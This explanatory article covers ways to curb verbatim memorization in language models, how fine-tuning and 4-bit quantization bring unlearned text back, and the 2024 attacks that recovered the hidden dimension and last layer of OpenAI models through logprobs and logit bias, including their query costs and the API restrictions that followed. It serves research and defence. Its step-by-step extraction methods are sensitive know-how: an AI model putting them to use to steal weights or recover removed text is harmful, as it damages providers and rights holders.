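Here π(x) is the probability the model gives text x, and π₀(x) is the probability it gave x before this training. β sets the strength, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the ratio π(x)/π₀(x) is 1 for both texts, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the paraphrase and halving that of the original lowers the loss to −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

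The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B, a chat-trained version of it. For the web, book and quotation tests, it shows the percentage of answers that reproduced more than half of the original text in the right order. For creative writing, it shows the percentage of 11-word runs that also occur in The Pile.

| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Famous quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
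| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| The same weights, copying on | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

The tests used no passages from the ParaPO training set, so the model had learned to avoid copying in general. By contrast, the two unlearning methods that Chen and colleagues tried on the same books brought copying from the books close to zero but barely changed it in creative writing, where one method gave 16.9 and the other 17.7.

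The last two rows of the table also show that ParaPO doesn't remove the memorized text. For these rows, Chen and colleagues trained the model to obey a line in the system prompt that allows or forbids copying. Changing that line without changing the weights raised quotation recall from 10.5% to 27.5%. They conclude that the model keeps the text and learns when not to reproduce it.

ParaPO is therefore a specialized form of alignment. Fine-tuning would probably weaken it, since Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened GPT-4o's ordinary alignment. Chen and colleagues did not test ParaPO against fine-tuning or on models above 8 billion weights, and they note that larger models memorize more.

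### Unlearning, and how the text comes back

Unlearning methods train a finished model to stop producing particular material. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to lower the probability of each token in that material. Used alone, it severely degrades the model's performance on other text, so researchers usually add a second training objective to preserve that performance.

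Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning removes memorized text in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to memorize an excerpt from a *Harry Potter* novel, then used gradient ascent and other methods to make it forget. Next, they fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the excerpt. The model again completed passages from the novel, some word for word. The test used only 15 passages of 80 words, but the attacker needed just public facts and a fine-tuning service.

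A smaller experiment suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the pair until it never produced it. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model wrote "Anthony Mark" in all 100 tests when the original data had seven repetitions of the pair, but never when it had one. The unlearning had made both names less likely, but the link between them survived, so restoring one name brought back the other.

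Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned text even when the fine-tuning text covers a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a shared topic plays only a limited part and traced most of the effect to the rigid sentence structure of the unlearned text. Breaking up that structure before unlearning, as the paper proposes, made the forgotten text less likely to return.

Text can also return without any further training. Companies often use quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, to make the model cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding weights to 4 bits undid much of the unlearning. With unlearning methods that also protect the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding and 83% after.

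Quantization can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. The step between allowed values is the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 35. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change disappears, while at 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 34.4. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid harming the rest of the model, so 4-bit rounding erases many of them.

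The effect on verbatim recall of the *Harry Potter* novels was large. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's continuations match the books:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without them | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, kept close to the original model's predictions on other text | 13.0 | 75.6 |
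| Unlearned by gradient ascent, with ordinary training on other text | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Unlearned by negative preference optimization, with ordinary training on other text | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Negative preference optimization is a gentler variant of gradient ascent. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did little harm. An API customer can't round a closed model's weights, but a provider might do so to save money after testing the full-precision version.

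Zhang and colleagues proposed larger changes to a few selected parts of the network. With these changes, the negative-preference method still scored 0.0 after rounding, but its score for related knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 57.0 to 46.1. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven methods on Llama 3 8B and found none that combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding. Newer methods resist rounding better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that verbatim recall of the test books and news articles stayed low at 4 bits.

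Fine-tuning is harder to withstand. *RepSelect* (2026) describes one of the more demanding tests, which included rounding, fine-tuning on loosely related text and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. For every method tested, no other attack was stronger than fine-tuning on text closely related to the forgotten material. The work concerned dangerous biology knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, so it is only indirect evidence about copied text.

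### Editing one passage at a time

A provider can try to remove a known passage without retraining by finding the parts of the network that produce it and changing only those. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, did this by editing individual neurons. Each neuron adds a vector to the model's running calculation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Switching the neuron off would remove everything it does, so their method changes the vector just enough to make the next memorized token less likely, while affecting other tokens as little as possible.

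How well the method works depends on the token. It specifies a large change, but the model's structure allows only a fraction c of it. At the main setting, an edit multiplies the neuron's push toward the token by 1 − 21c. With c = 0.04, 16% of the push remains. With c = 0.2, the factor is −3.2, so the neuron pushes against the token. The results fit this pattern. After one position was edited, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 could still be recovered, compared with 43% of those at 0.2 or above.

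Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages for which the open model OLMo-7B, given the opening words, had reproduced the next 20 tokens. After about five changes per passage at several positions, the model still reproduced 14.5% of these continuations when it always chose its likeliest token. Collecting 21 outputs per passage, using different ways of choosing tokens, recovered 24.5%. An earlier editing method, REVS, left 32.0% recoverable in the same test but did better on the three other models. Allowing up to 20 changes per passage cut the figure for OLMo-7B to 2.1%.

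Stronger edits did more damage. In other sentences where the edited token was the right answer, five changes made 19% of previously correct predictions wrong, and 20 changes made 53% wrong. Damage also accumulated across passages. Hakimi and colleagues measured it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity started at 16.6 and rose by 1.3 after edits for 50 passages, and by 53 on average after 100. The increase ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits.

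They warn that the information may remain in the model even when their tests fail to recover a passage, and they did not fine-tune the edited models to see whether it returned. Other research suggests that local edits are unlikely to remove memorized text completely. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for closer study of training, cites experiments in which verbatim memorization depended on the model's general language ability and could not be traced to specific weights alone.

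The tests of ParaPO, unlearning and editing described here used models of at most 8 billion weights, and none of these papers reports a commercial provider using the methods. Editing also requires knowing the passage in advance. Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200, while editing OLMo-7B to remove just 100 passages badly damaged the model on average.

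## How logprobs and logit bias gave away a model's last layer, 2023 to March 2024

Erasing memorized text does not protect a model's weights, because the attack on the last layer works regardless of the training data. Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They had a working version that November and published it in March 2024. The same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* described much the same attack, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found independently.

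### How the outputs reveal the hidden dimension

A model computes its logits as z = Wh, where h is the hidden vector of length d (the hidden dimension) and W is the output projection matrix. W has one row per token and one column per entry of h, so it has far more rows than columns. In LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so the model computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, and anyone who knows enough of the logits can work out the rest.

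Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and suppose that its API returns raw logits. Three prompts might give these results:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Prompt C, h = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| roof | (1, −2) | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| moon | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 |

For example, the logit of "roof" for prompt B is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −3. An outsider sees only the three columns of logits, not W or the hidden vectors. In every row, the entry for C is twice the entry for B minus the entry for A, so the third prompt adds no new information. Further prompts wouldn't either, because any two-number hidden vector is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 2).

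The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns one can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the hidden dimension. In general, the table of outputs is Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. Its rank can't exceed d, and it equals d as long as W and the hidden vectors use all d directions. An attacker therefore sends more than d different prompts and finds the point where new outputs stop increasing the rank. Logits for a few thousand tokens are enough, provided that is more than d.

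Real outputs contain small rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Both teams therefore used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a product UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, as are the columns of V, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each direction. The singular values of the toy table are 8.24, 2.68 and 0, and rounding errors would turn the 0 into a tiny positive number. The attacker sorts the values from largest to smallest and looks for the biggest ratio between neighbours, which separates the signal from the noise.

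Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose sizes they could look up:

| Model | Actual hidden dimension | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The one real miss, on GPT-2 Small, came from the model itself, whose hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision. At higher precision they vary in all 768, but very little in the last dozen or so. The attack measures how many directions a model uses, which can be slightly fewer than its designers provided.

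An attacker can also use the singular values to tell how a model normalizes the hidden vector just before the last layer. Most models do this step, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's average from each entry, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a constant vector, which hides the loss. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average. If the attacker subtracts the mean output from all the collected outputs, the constant cancels, and the number of significant singular values falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. OpenAI's ada and babbage showed this drop.

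Storing the weights at lower precision, which undid so much unlearning, doesn't affect this attack. It recovered the same hidden dimension from LLaMA 7B after the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits. This is expected, since rounding changes the entries of W but not its width.

### Recovering the matrix, up to an unknown factor

The outputs also contain information about W itself. Columns A and B of the toy table form a four-by-two matrix equal to W · G, where G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). An attacker who knew G could undo the multiplication and recover W, but the API reveals only the product.

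With a real model, the attacker collects more than d outputs and lets the decomposition combine them, which gives a more precise result. Since Q = WH and Q = UΣVᵀ, multiplying both by V gives

UΣ = W · (HV) = W · G.

The attacker can calculate the left side after dropping the singular values that are only noise. G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix.

More queries can't determine which G is correct. A second toy model could have columns A and B as its last layer, so that its row for "mat" is (2, 1), its row for "sofa" is (1, 2), and so on. If its earlier layers turn prompt A into the hidden vector (1, 0) and prompt B into (0, 1), its logits for "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "moon" on prompt A are 2, 1, 0 and −1, as before. If its earlier layers adjust every other hidden vector in the same way, the two models produce the same logits for every prompt, though their last layers have different weights.

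Normalization in a real model gives every hidden vector the same length, so the vectors all lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits lie on its surface. The ellipsoid's shape determines W up to a rotation or reflection, because rotating or reflecting a sphere leaves it unchanged. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,048,576 to 523,776.

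The improvement would require 525,825 full outputs for a model of that size, instead of slightly more than 1,024. The computing time can grow with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension could multiply the time by 64. Carlini and colleagues showed that the method works on the tiny Pythia-14M but called it prohibitive for large models. On OpenAI's models, they used the less demanding version, which leaves G unknown. Later work, including an algorithm in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), also fits an ellipse to a model's logprobs to determine the last layer.

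No method that has only the logits can recover the last rotation. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting W to match leaves every logit unchanged. An attacker would need some other knowledge about W, which Carlini and colleagues suggest could come from how the weights are stored. If a provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, the entries of the true W can take only a few values, and almost any wrong guess at G would produce entries that don't fit. Finding the right G is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, although particular cases might be easier.

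### Rebuilding the logits from a few logprobs

No production API known to Carlini and colleagues returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs and let customers bias up to 300 tokens. A bias can lift any token into the top five, but it also changes every logprob because the probabilities must still add up to one. The attackers needed a way to cancel that change.

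They did it by comparing two tokens in the same answer. Let R be the token that the model ranks first without any bias, and let i be a token whose logit the attacker wants. The attacker adds B to the logit of i and reads both logprobs:

y_R = z_R − ln N

y_i = z_i + B − ln N

N is the sum of e to the power of each logit, with the bias included. The attacker doesn't know N, but it is the same in both lines and disappears when one subtracts the second from the first:

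y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B, so z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

Carlini and colleagues print the formula with the sign of B reversed, evidently by mistake. Finlayson and colleagues' version matches the one above.

Suppose that the toy model's API shows only the top two logprobs, and that a customer sends prompt A three times:

| Bias | Logprobs shown | Calculation | Difference from "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
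| None | mat −0.440, sofa −1.440 | −0.440 + 1.440 | 1 |
| 4 on "roof" | roof −0.176, mat −2.176 | −2.176 + 0.176 + 4 | 2 |
| 4 on "moon" | moon −0.440, mat −1.440 | −1.440 + 0.440 + 4 | 3 |

With "mat" set to 0, the logits are 0, −1, −2 and −3. The true logits were 2, 1, 0 and −1, so every value is too low by 2. This missing constant can differ between prompts, but it doesn't affect the attack. The attacker subtracts the logit of one fixed token from every entry in a column, which has the same effect as subtracting that token's row from every row of W. The result is still a matrix with d columns multiplied by h, so the argument about rank still holds.

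An API that shows five logprobs leaves room for four new tokens beside the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Both teams worked out how to drop the reference token and solve for five logits at once, but both found this method numerically unstable. A large bias gives the five promoted tokens nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny share that is left, which rounding errors swamp. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the five-token method recovered logits to 11.5 bits of precision and needed 0.64 queries per logit, since many queries had to be repeated with a different bias. The four-token method reached 23 bits with 0.25 queries per logit.

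Carlini and colleagues saved more by making each query cover several prompts. They biased one token so strongly that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a smaller bias that ranked them just behind it. Each repetition lengthened the text, so each new position counted as a different prompt and returned four more logits.

Finlayson and colleagues ran into a different problem. OpenAI's API didn't always give the same answer to the same query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. They modelled the API as choosing at random among a few slightly different versions of each output. To identify which version had answered, they left the top two tokens unbiased and measured the gap between their logprobs, which doesn't depend on the bias applied to other tokens. This left room for only three new tokens per query. With four versions, they estimated that recovering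 one full output would take about 133,000 queries.

Neither attack works once a provider removes logit bias, as Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. Anthropic never offered the option, so its models were not exposed. Logprobs mainly made the attack cheaper, and Carlini and colleagues also found ways to carry it out without them.

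### Five OpenAI models and their prices

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models. The table shows what they recovered and how much it cost:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
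| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right, including the two it asked the researchers not to publish. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage. To keep the other three models' weights secure, they did not run this step on them and instead estimated its cost from each model's size.

The attack cost little but took many queries. If ada's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, recovering its full last layer at four logits per query would take 1,024 × 50,000 ÷ 4, or about 13 million queries. Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 20 million. Finding only the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries, because the attacker can ignore most of the vocabulary.

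According to the paper's abstract, recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's full last layer would cost under $2,000. That figure is for the instruct model. Recovering the layer of the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, would cost four times as much. A likely reason is that customers also pay for the tokens the chat format added, about seven per query.

To check the two stolen layers, Carlini and colleagues chose the G that made each one fit the true weights best and measured the remaining error. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times larger. This is convincing evidence that the method works. But an attacker without the true weights can't choose G this way, and so would have recovered each layer only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

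Before the attack, outsiders had only indirect estimates of these models' sizes. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, had compared the API models' scores on four benchmarks with OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 models of known size. It concluded that ada had about 350 million weights and babbage about 1.3 billion, but called the evidence suggestive but not ironclad. The attack gives the exact width of one layer rather than an estimate of the total number of weights.

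### The estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues first tested their method on open Pythia models with hidden dimensions between 512 and 1,024. Each time, the singular values dropped exactly at the model's hidden dimension. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a newer version than the one Carlini and colleagues had attacked. The singular values of those outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

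They nevertheless estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, arguing that designers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs could only make the count too high. About 500 corrupted outputs among the 6,000 would explain the difference. They estimated that such findings about gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $1,000.

The measurement is better evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650 than for a hidden dimension of 4,096. Hidden dimensions are often not powers of two. Two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536. A dimension of 4,608, which is nine times 512, is within the observed range and would not require any corrupted outputs. The figure that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues might have settled the question, although it is for earlier versions of the model.

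Finlayson and colleagues also guessed the size of the whole model. Most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, so they thought it likely that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number. This inference depends on the estimate of 4,096 and on the model having ordinary proportions. It also covers only the weights active for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some parts of the network for each token, so its total could be much higher.

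### What someone can do with the last layer

The last layer is a small part of a large model, and it can't produce text without the layers before it. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, just under 2% of the weights. In LLaMA 65B it is about 0.4%. Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but they considered the attack important because nobody had taken precise information about the weights of a deployed language model before.

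The stolen layer lets an attacker recover a model's full output with fewer queries. In the toy model, the logit of "roof" is always the logit of "mat" minus twice that of "sofa", and the logit of "moon" is always that of "sofa" minus that of "mat". An attacker who knows this can look up the logits of "mat" and "sofa" for a new prompt and calculate the other two. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new full output would take about 800 queries instead of 20,000. Someone must first collect the 4,096 outputs that define the pattern, at an estimated cost of $410 to $2,724 depending on the method, but could then share them with others.

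A model's full output probabilities help anyone who wants to train a copy of it or reconstruct a prompt that the provider keeps hidden. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the low rank of these outputs to reconstruct prompts. The low rank means that the logprobs of a suitable set of tokens determine the final hidden vector, up to an unknown linear transformation. Both kinds of attack existed before 2024, and knowing the last layer only makes them more efficient.

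Customers can use the same information to check on a provider. Each model can produce a different set of outputs, and that set works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues found that a single output from one training stage of Pythia-70M fitted that stage and none of the others they tried, not even the stages just before and after. If a commercial model's answers change but its new outputs still fit the old signature, the last layer is the same, and the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the new outputs don't fit, the provider has probably fine-tuned or replaced the whole model. A signature could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, although slight fine-tuning would avoid detection.

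For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues prefer to call the leak a feature, and concluded that providers didn't need to change their APIs. That is a reasonable position for customers who want to know what model they are getting, but less attractive to a company that treats its model's size as a trade secret. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and proposed defences against it.

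### Why the attack stops at one layer

Earlier model-stealing attacks had copied whole networks almost exactly, but only small ones, and they didn't work on language models. Many of them make tiny changes to the input and measure how the output changes, which an attacker can't do with a language model because it accepts only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues instead started at the output end of the network, where the last step is a matrix multiplication.

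The layers below the last one are harder to steal because they are not linear. The attack depends on the last layer being linear, which means that if a hidden vector is the sum of two others, its logits are the sum of theirs. The lower layers include curved functions, for which the output of a sum is not the sum of the outputs. Carlini and colleagues say that even one such function breaks the attack, and they saw no obvious way around it.

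Khilar argues that a better technique wouldn't recover the whole second-to-last layer, because much of it has no effect on the outputs. In a toy network with a hidden dimension of 64, the vectors that enter that layer vary in only 8 directions. One of the layer's matrices has 32 rows and 64 columns, or 2,048 weights. An owner could change how the matrix acts on the other 56 directions without altering any output, which leaves the equivalent of 32 × 56 = 1,792 weights undetermined. An outsider can't be sure how wide the layer is either. Khilar widened it from 32 units to 34 by adding two units whose effects cancel each other, and the outputs stayed the same.

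The example proves that different networks can be indistinguishable from outside, but the share of weights it hides comes from using only 8 of 64 directions. In most of the open models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the final hidden vectors used every direction or all but one. If the vectors deeper in a real model are equally varied, far fewer of its weights would be hidden this way, and the main obstacle to recovering the weights would be the difficulty of the calculation. Khilar leaves the question open for realistic models.

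## The API restrictions of March 2024 and what they cost an attacker

OpenAI and Google could not remove what made the last-layer attack possible from models they were already selling, but they could limit how much of each output customers could see. Carlini and colleagues warned both companies in December 2023 and waited the customary 90 days to publish their paper. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

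### What the two companies changed

OpenAI had already stopped customers from using the echo and logprobs options together in 2023, though it still allowed either one alone. Echo returned the customer's prompt along with the answer, and adding logprobs showed the probability the model assigned to each token of the prompt. The combination would have suited the attack very well, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 prefixes, one ending at each token, and a single request would have returned logprobs for all of them. Carlini and colleagues proposed the same restriction for logit bias and logprobs.

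OpenAI's API still accepted requests that used both logit bias and logprobs, but the bias no longer affected the logprobs. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that since 3 March the bias still influenced which token the model chose but had stopped changing the logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found that as of 4 March a negative bias no longer removed a token from the list of most likely tokens, and that the list could now hold 20 tokens instead of five. Before the change, a 20-token list would have revealed 19 new logits per query instead of four, but now it shows only more of the tokens that the model already ranks highest.

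Customers had little other information about the change. OpenAI's help page on logit bias doesn't mention logprobs, and OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the change. The *Changelog* does record that OpenAI added logprobs to its chat API on 15 December 2023. If that API offered no logprobs before then, the chat models were vulnerable to the cheap attack for only 79 days.

Google's change is harder to establish. According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies limited customers' ability to send logprobs and logit bias in one query, but they give no further details about Google. Google had only recently added the two options to its Python software for developers, in a version whose release notes (*pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.38.0* (2023)) are dated 11 December 2023. A much later version of Google Cloud's reference page still lists both as settings for its older text models. These documents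 show that the software accepted both settings, but not how Google's servers handled a request that used them together.

Google's newer Gemini API appears to have no logit bias parameter. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer moving a company's products from OpenAI to Gemini asks Google to add one, and someone promised in reply to pass the request to the product team. Whatever Google's reason for omitting it, the omission blocks the attack more completely than OpenAI's rule does.

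### Why the cheap method stopped working

The cheap method used a bias to lift a hidden token into the list of logprobs, where the attacker could compare it with a reference token. In the toy model from the previous section, the logits for prompt A are 2 for "mat", 1 for "sofa", 0 for "roof" and −1 for "moon", and the API shows the two highest logprobs. The table shows the result of adding a bias of 4 to "roof":

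| Rule | Logprobs shown | Chance that the model writes "roof" |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | roof −0.176, mat −2.176 | 84% |
| Since March 2024 | mat −0.440, sofa −1.440 | 84% |

The software now computes the probabilities twice, once without the bias to show the customer and once with it to choose the token. No bias can make "roof" or "moon" appear among the probabilities the customer sees, so an attacker has nothing to subtract. The change also ended other methods of this kind. The article *llm api probs*, on recovering hidden logprobs through logit bias, now includes a note that its methods no longer apply to OpenAI's API.

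Milder limits would not have been enough. Suppose that an API showed only the top token's logprob and allowed no bias except −1. Carlini and colleagues consider this stricter than anything a provider would adopt in practice, and it still leaks. Lowering the logit of one token slightly raises the probability of every other token, including the top one, and the size of the rise depends on how probable the lowered token was. If y is the top token's logprob without the bias and y′ is its logprob with it, the lowered token's probability is

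p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) ÷ (1 − 1/e).

In the earlier three-token example, the logits of "mat", "sofa" and "roof" are 2, 1 and 0, and the logprob of "mat" is −0.408. A bias of −1 on "sofa" raises it to −0.240, and the formula gives 0.245, the correct probability of "sofa", which the API never returned. The method is imprecise for rare tokens, because applying the same bias to a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top logprob by only about 0.0000006, which rounding can easily hide. OpenAI's change defeats this method too, because y and y′ are now always equal.

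### Working out logits from the winning token

The bias still affects which token the model chooses, and that choice gives information about the logits. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token with the highest logit. In the toy model, "mat" leads "roof" by 2. With a bias of 1 on "roof", the model still outputs "mat", but with a bias of 3 it outputs "roof", so the gap is between 1 and 3. Each further query can halve that range, so ten queries can narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1 (100 ÷ 2¹⁰).

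Biasing several tokens at once gives more information per query. If an attacker adds 1.5 to "sofa", 1.8 to "roof" and 2 to "moon", and the model answers "sofa", the attacker learns that "sofa" trails the unbiased "mat" by at most 1.5, leads "roof" by at least 0.3 and leads "moon" by at least 0.5. Carlini and colleagues combined many such comparisons to narrow down all the logits together. They chose biases that made every token about equally likely to be the answer, because a predictable answer gives no new information.

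Their results for the main methods are below. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

| What the API reveals | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, with bias | Four tokens compared with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top logprob, with bias | One token lowered by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Only the chosen token | One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
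| Only the chosen token | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Only the chosen token | Many tokens at once, with balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

No method of this kind could do much better, at least under the assumptions that Carlini and colleagues made. If a customer can bias 300 tokens, each response is one of about 300 tokens and carries at most log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits of information. Finding a logit within a range of width 100, with 18 bits of precision after the binary point, takes log₂ 100 + 18, or 24.6, bits. An attacker therefore needs at least three queries per logit, not far below the 3.7 that Carlini and colleagues achieved.

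This lower limit assumes that every value in the range is equally likely and that the logits are independent. Real logits probably cluster, as Carlini and colleagues concede, and an attacker who knew roughly where might need fewer than three queries.

### The price before and after

Finding the hidden dimension of a model with 2,048 dimensions takes the logits of about 2,100 tokens for each of about 2,100 prompts, or 4.4 million logits. Before March 2024, an attacker needed 0.25 queries per logit, or about 1.1 million queries. The restrictions raised this to 3.7 queries per logit, or about 16 million queries. At a rate limit of 1,000 queries a minute, the attack would take about 11 days instead of 18 hours.

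Stealing the whole last layer requires logits for the entire vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2,048 prompts, the restrictions raise the number of queries from 51 million to about 760 million. At the same query rate, the attack would take 17 months instead of five weeks. An attacker could shorten that by using many accounts, at the risk of attracting attention.

Carlini and colleagues put the overall difference in cost at a factor of ten, while their queries per logit imply almost 15. Applying both factors to the prices they reported or estimated for the full last layer gives the following:

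| Model | With logprobs and bias together | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $4 | $40 to $60 |
| babbage | $12 | $120 to $180 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $2,000 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $8,000 | $80,000 to $120,000 |

Under the restrictions, finding only the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost $8,000 to $12,000, up from $800. A competitor might pay that out of curiosity, but few others would.

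Finlayson and colleagues estimated a larger increase for a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000. By their estimate, collecting the outputs that define its last layer would cost $410 to $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without, about 32 to 40 times as much. They assume that an attacker tests one token at a time and needs eight queries for each. At 3.7 queries per logit, the same job would cost about $7,600.

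Both sets of figures are for an API that always gives the same answer to the same query, but Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's did not. Inconsistent answers would produce contradictory comparisons and force the attacker to repeat queries. Carlini and colleagues used only logprobs to attack OpenAI's models, because the other methods would have cost them much more. They published code that tests those methods without querying an API. An attacker also can no longer cover several prompts with one query, which required reading the logprobs of tokens other than the selected one. The real increase was therefore probably larger than 15.

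Finlayson and colleagues still doubt that expense is a sufficient defence. Once an attacker has collected the outputs that define the last layer, each new full output takes about 32,000 queries without logprobs, compared with 800,000 for someone starting from nothing. This helps an attacker who wants many full outputs, but it doesn't make the last layer cheaper to steal, because most of the work of stealing it is collecting those first outputs. Anyone who collected them cheaply before 3 March 2024 could have kept using them for as long as OpenAI left that model's last layer unchanged.

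The cost of an attack also depends on other settings. If the model chooses tokens at random, an attacker must repeat each query to find the most likely token, so the logprob-free methods rely on a temperature of zero. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, doesn't return logprobs or let customers set the temperature. A reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that Google has also stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 3 models.

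### What customers lost

Some developers had been combining logit bias and logprobs much as the attackers did. One had GPT-4 answer multiple-choice questions and wanted to know how confident it was in each of the five options. With a bias of 100 on the letters A to E, the API had returned exactly those five tokens with their logprobs. After the change, the list contained "B", "The", "Option" and two other forms of "B". The developer could see that the model was almost certain of B but no longer had figures for A, C, D or E. A reply in the thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, explains that OpenAI had withdrawn the biased logprobs because researchers could use them to work out the model's parameters.

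The bias still forces the model to choose one of the five letters, so a developer can instead estimate each letter's probability by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. But after 1,000 requests, the estimate for an option with a true share of 50% would still have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and an option with a share of one in 20,000 would probably not appear at all. The old method gave both figures precisely in one request.

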